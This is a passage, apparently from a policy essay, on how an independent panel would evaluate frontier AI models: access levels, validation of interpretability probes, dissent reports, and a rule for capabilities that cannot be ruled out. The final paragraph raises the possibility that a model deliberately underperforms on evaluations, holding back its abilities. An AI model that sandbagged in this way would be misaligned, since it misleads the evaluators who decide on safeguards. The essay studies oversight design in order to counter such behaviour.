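| Black-box | Query the model and see its outputs, with minimal background information | Minor updates, or models that pose little systemic risk |
| Grey-box | Also see some internals, with substantial information | Models with significant jumps in capability |
| White-box | Read all activations and retrain the model, with comprehensive information | Models whose release depends on the evaluation |

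A panel would need white-box access to look for all four kinds of internal finding. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that white-box access corresponds to what the code calls "more innovative" processes, so few outside evaluators are likely to get it soon. Seth and Sankarapu examined seven laws and other governance documents in detail and found none whose demands fully matched the access independent evaluators have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes independent audits of leading developers, recommends only the lower levels of assurance for now and says the technical means for the higher ones are not ready.

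Developers object that outside evaluators could leak trade secrets or weights and would take staff time to supervise. Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can analyse a model through a controlled interface without holding the weights. Contracts, temporary accounts and secure rooms on the developer's premises would add protection, as they do in other industries. These answers are reasonable for a small panel. More elaborate technical protections, such as secure enclaves, are not yet efficient enough for evaluators to rely on with very large models.

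The panel would also need methods validated on models of known capability. In these tests, the people applying a method should not know which models have the ability, and they should report hits and false alarms per model rather than per prompt. A developer that wanted to use a new probe in its favour would have to submit it to the same test.

IARC requires a written rationale that identifies the pivotal evidence. An AI panel should also state what its verdict would have been without the internal evidence, as in the four cases above. Readers who distrust interpretability could then see whether that evidence changed the verdict. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) go further and propose that decision-makers keep a register of what they do not understand and whether it matters. They worked through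 the idea for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried their tests of understanding on decision-makers.

At IARC, a summary of dissenting interpretations is optional. An AI panel should have to publish one, because its methods are newer and its members are more likely to disagree about them. It would also help if members graded the evidence individually before discussing it. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case recommend this order because early discussion can lead a group to overlook problems.

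Finally, the panel would need a written rule for what happens when it cannot exclude a capability. IARC has no such rule, since placing an agent in Group 3 does not oblige anyone to act. OpenAI tightened its security in August 2026 when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, but that was the company's own decision. Nobody can completely rule out an ability, so without a written rule a developer could invoke the phrase "cannot rule out" or ignore it as it pleased.

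One possible rule would require temporary safeguards when the verdict is "possible", or when an earlier reassurance relied on the model's failures and new evidence suggests it was holding back. The panel would name the further tests it wants, such as retraining by a second team, and set a deadline. The safeguards would end if those tests suggested that the model lacks the capability. If the deadline passed without the tests, the safeguards would stay, giving the developer a reason to grant the access the tests require.
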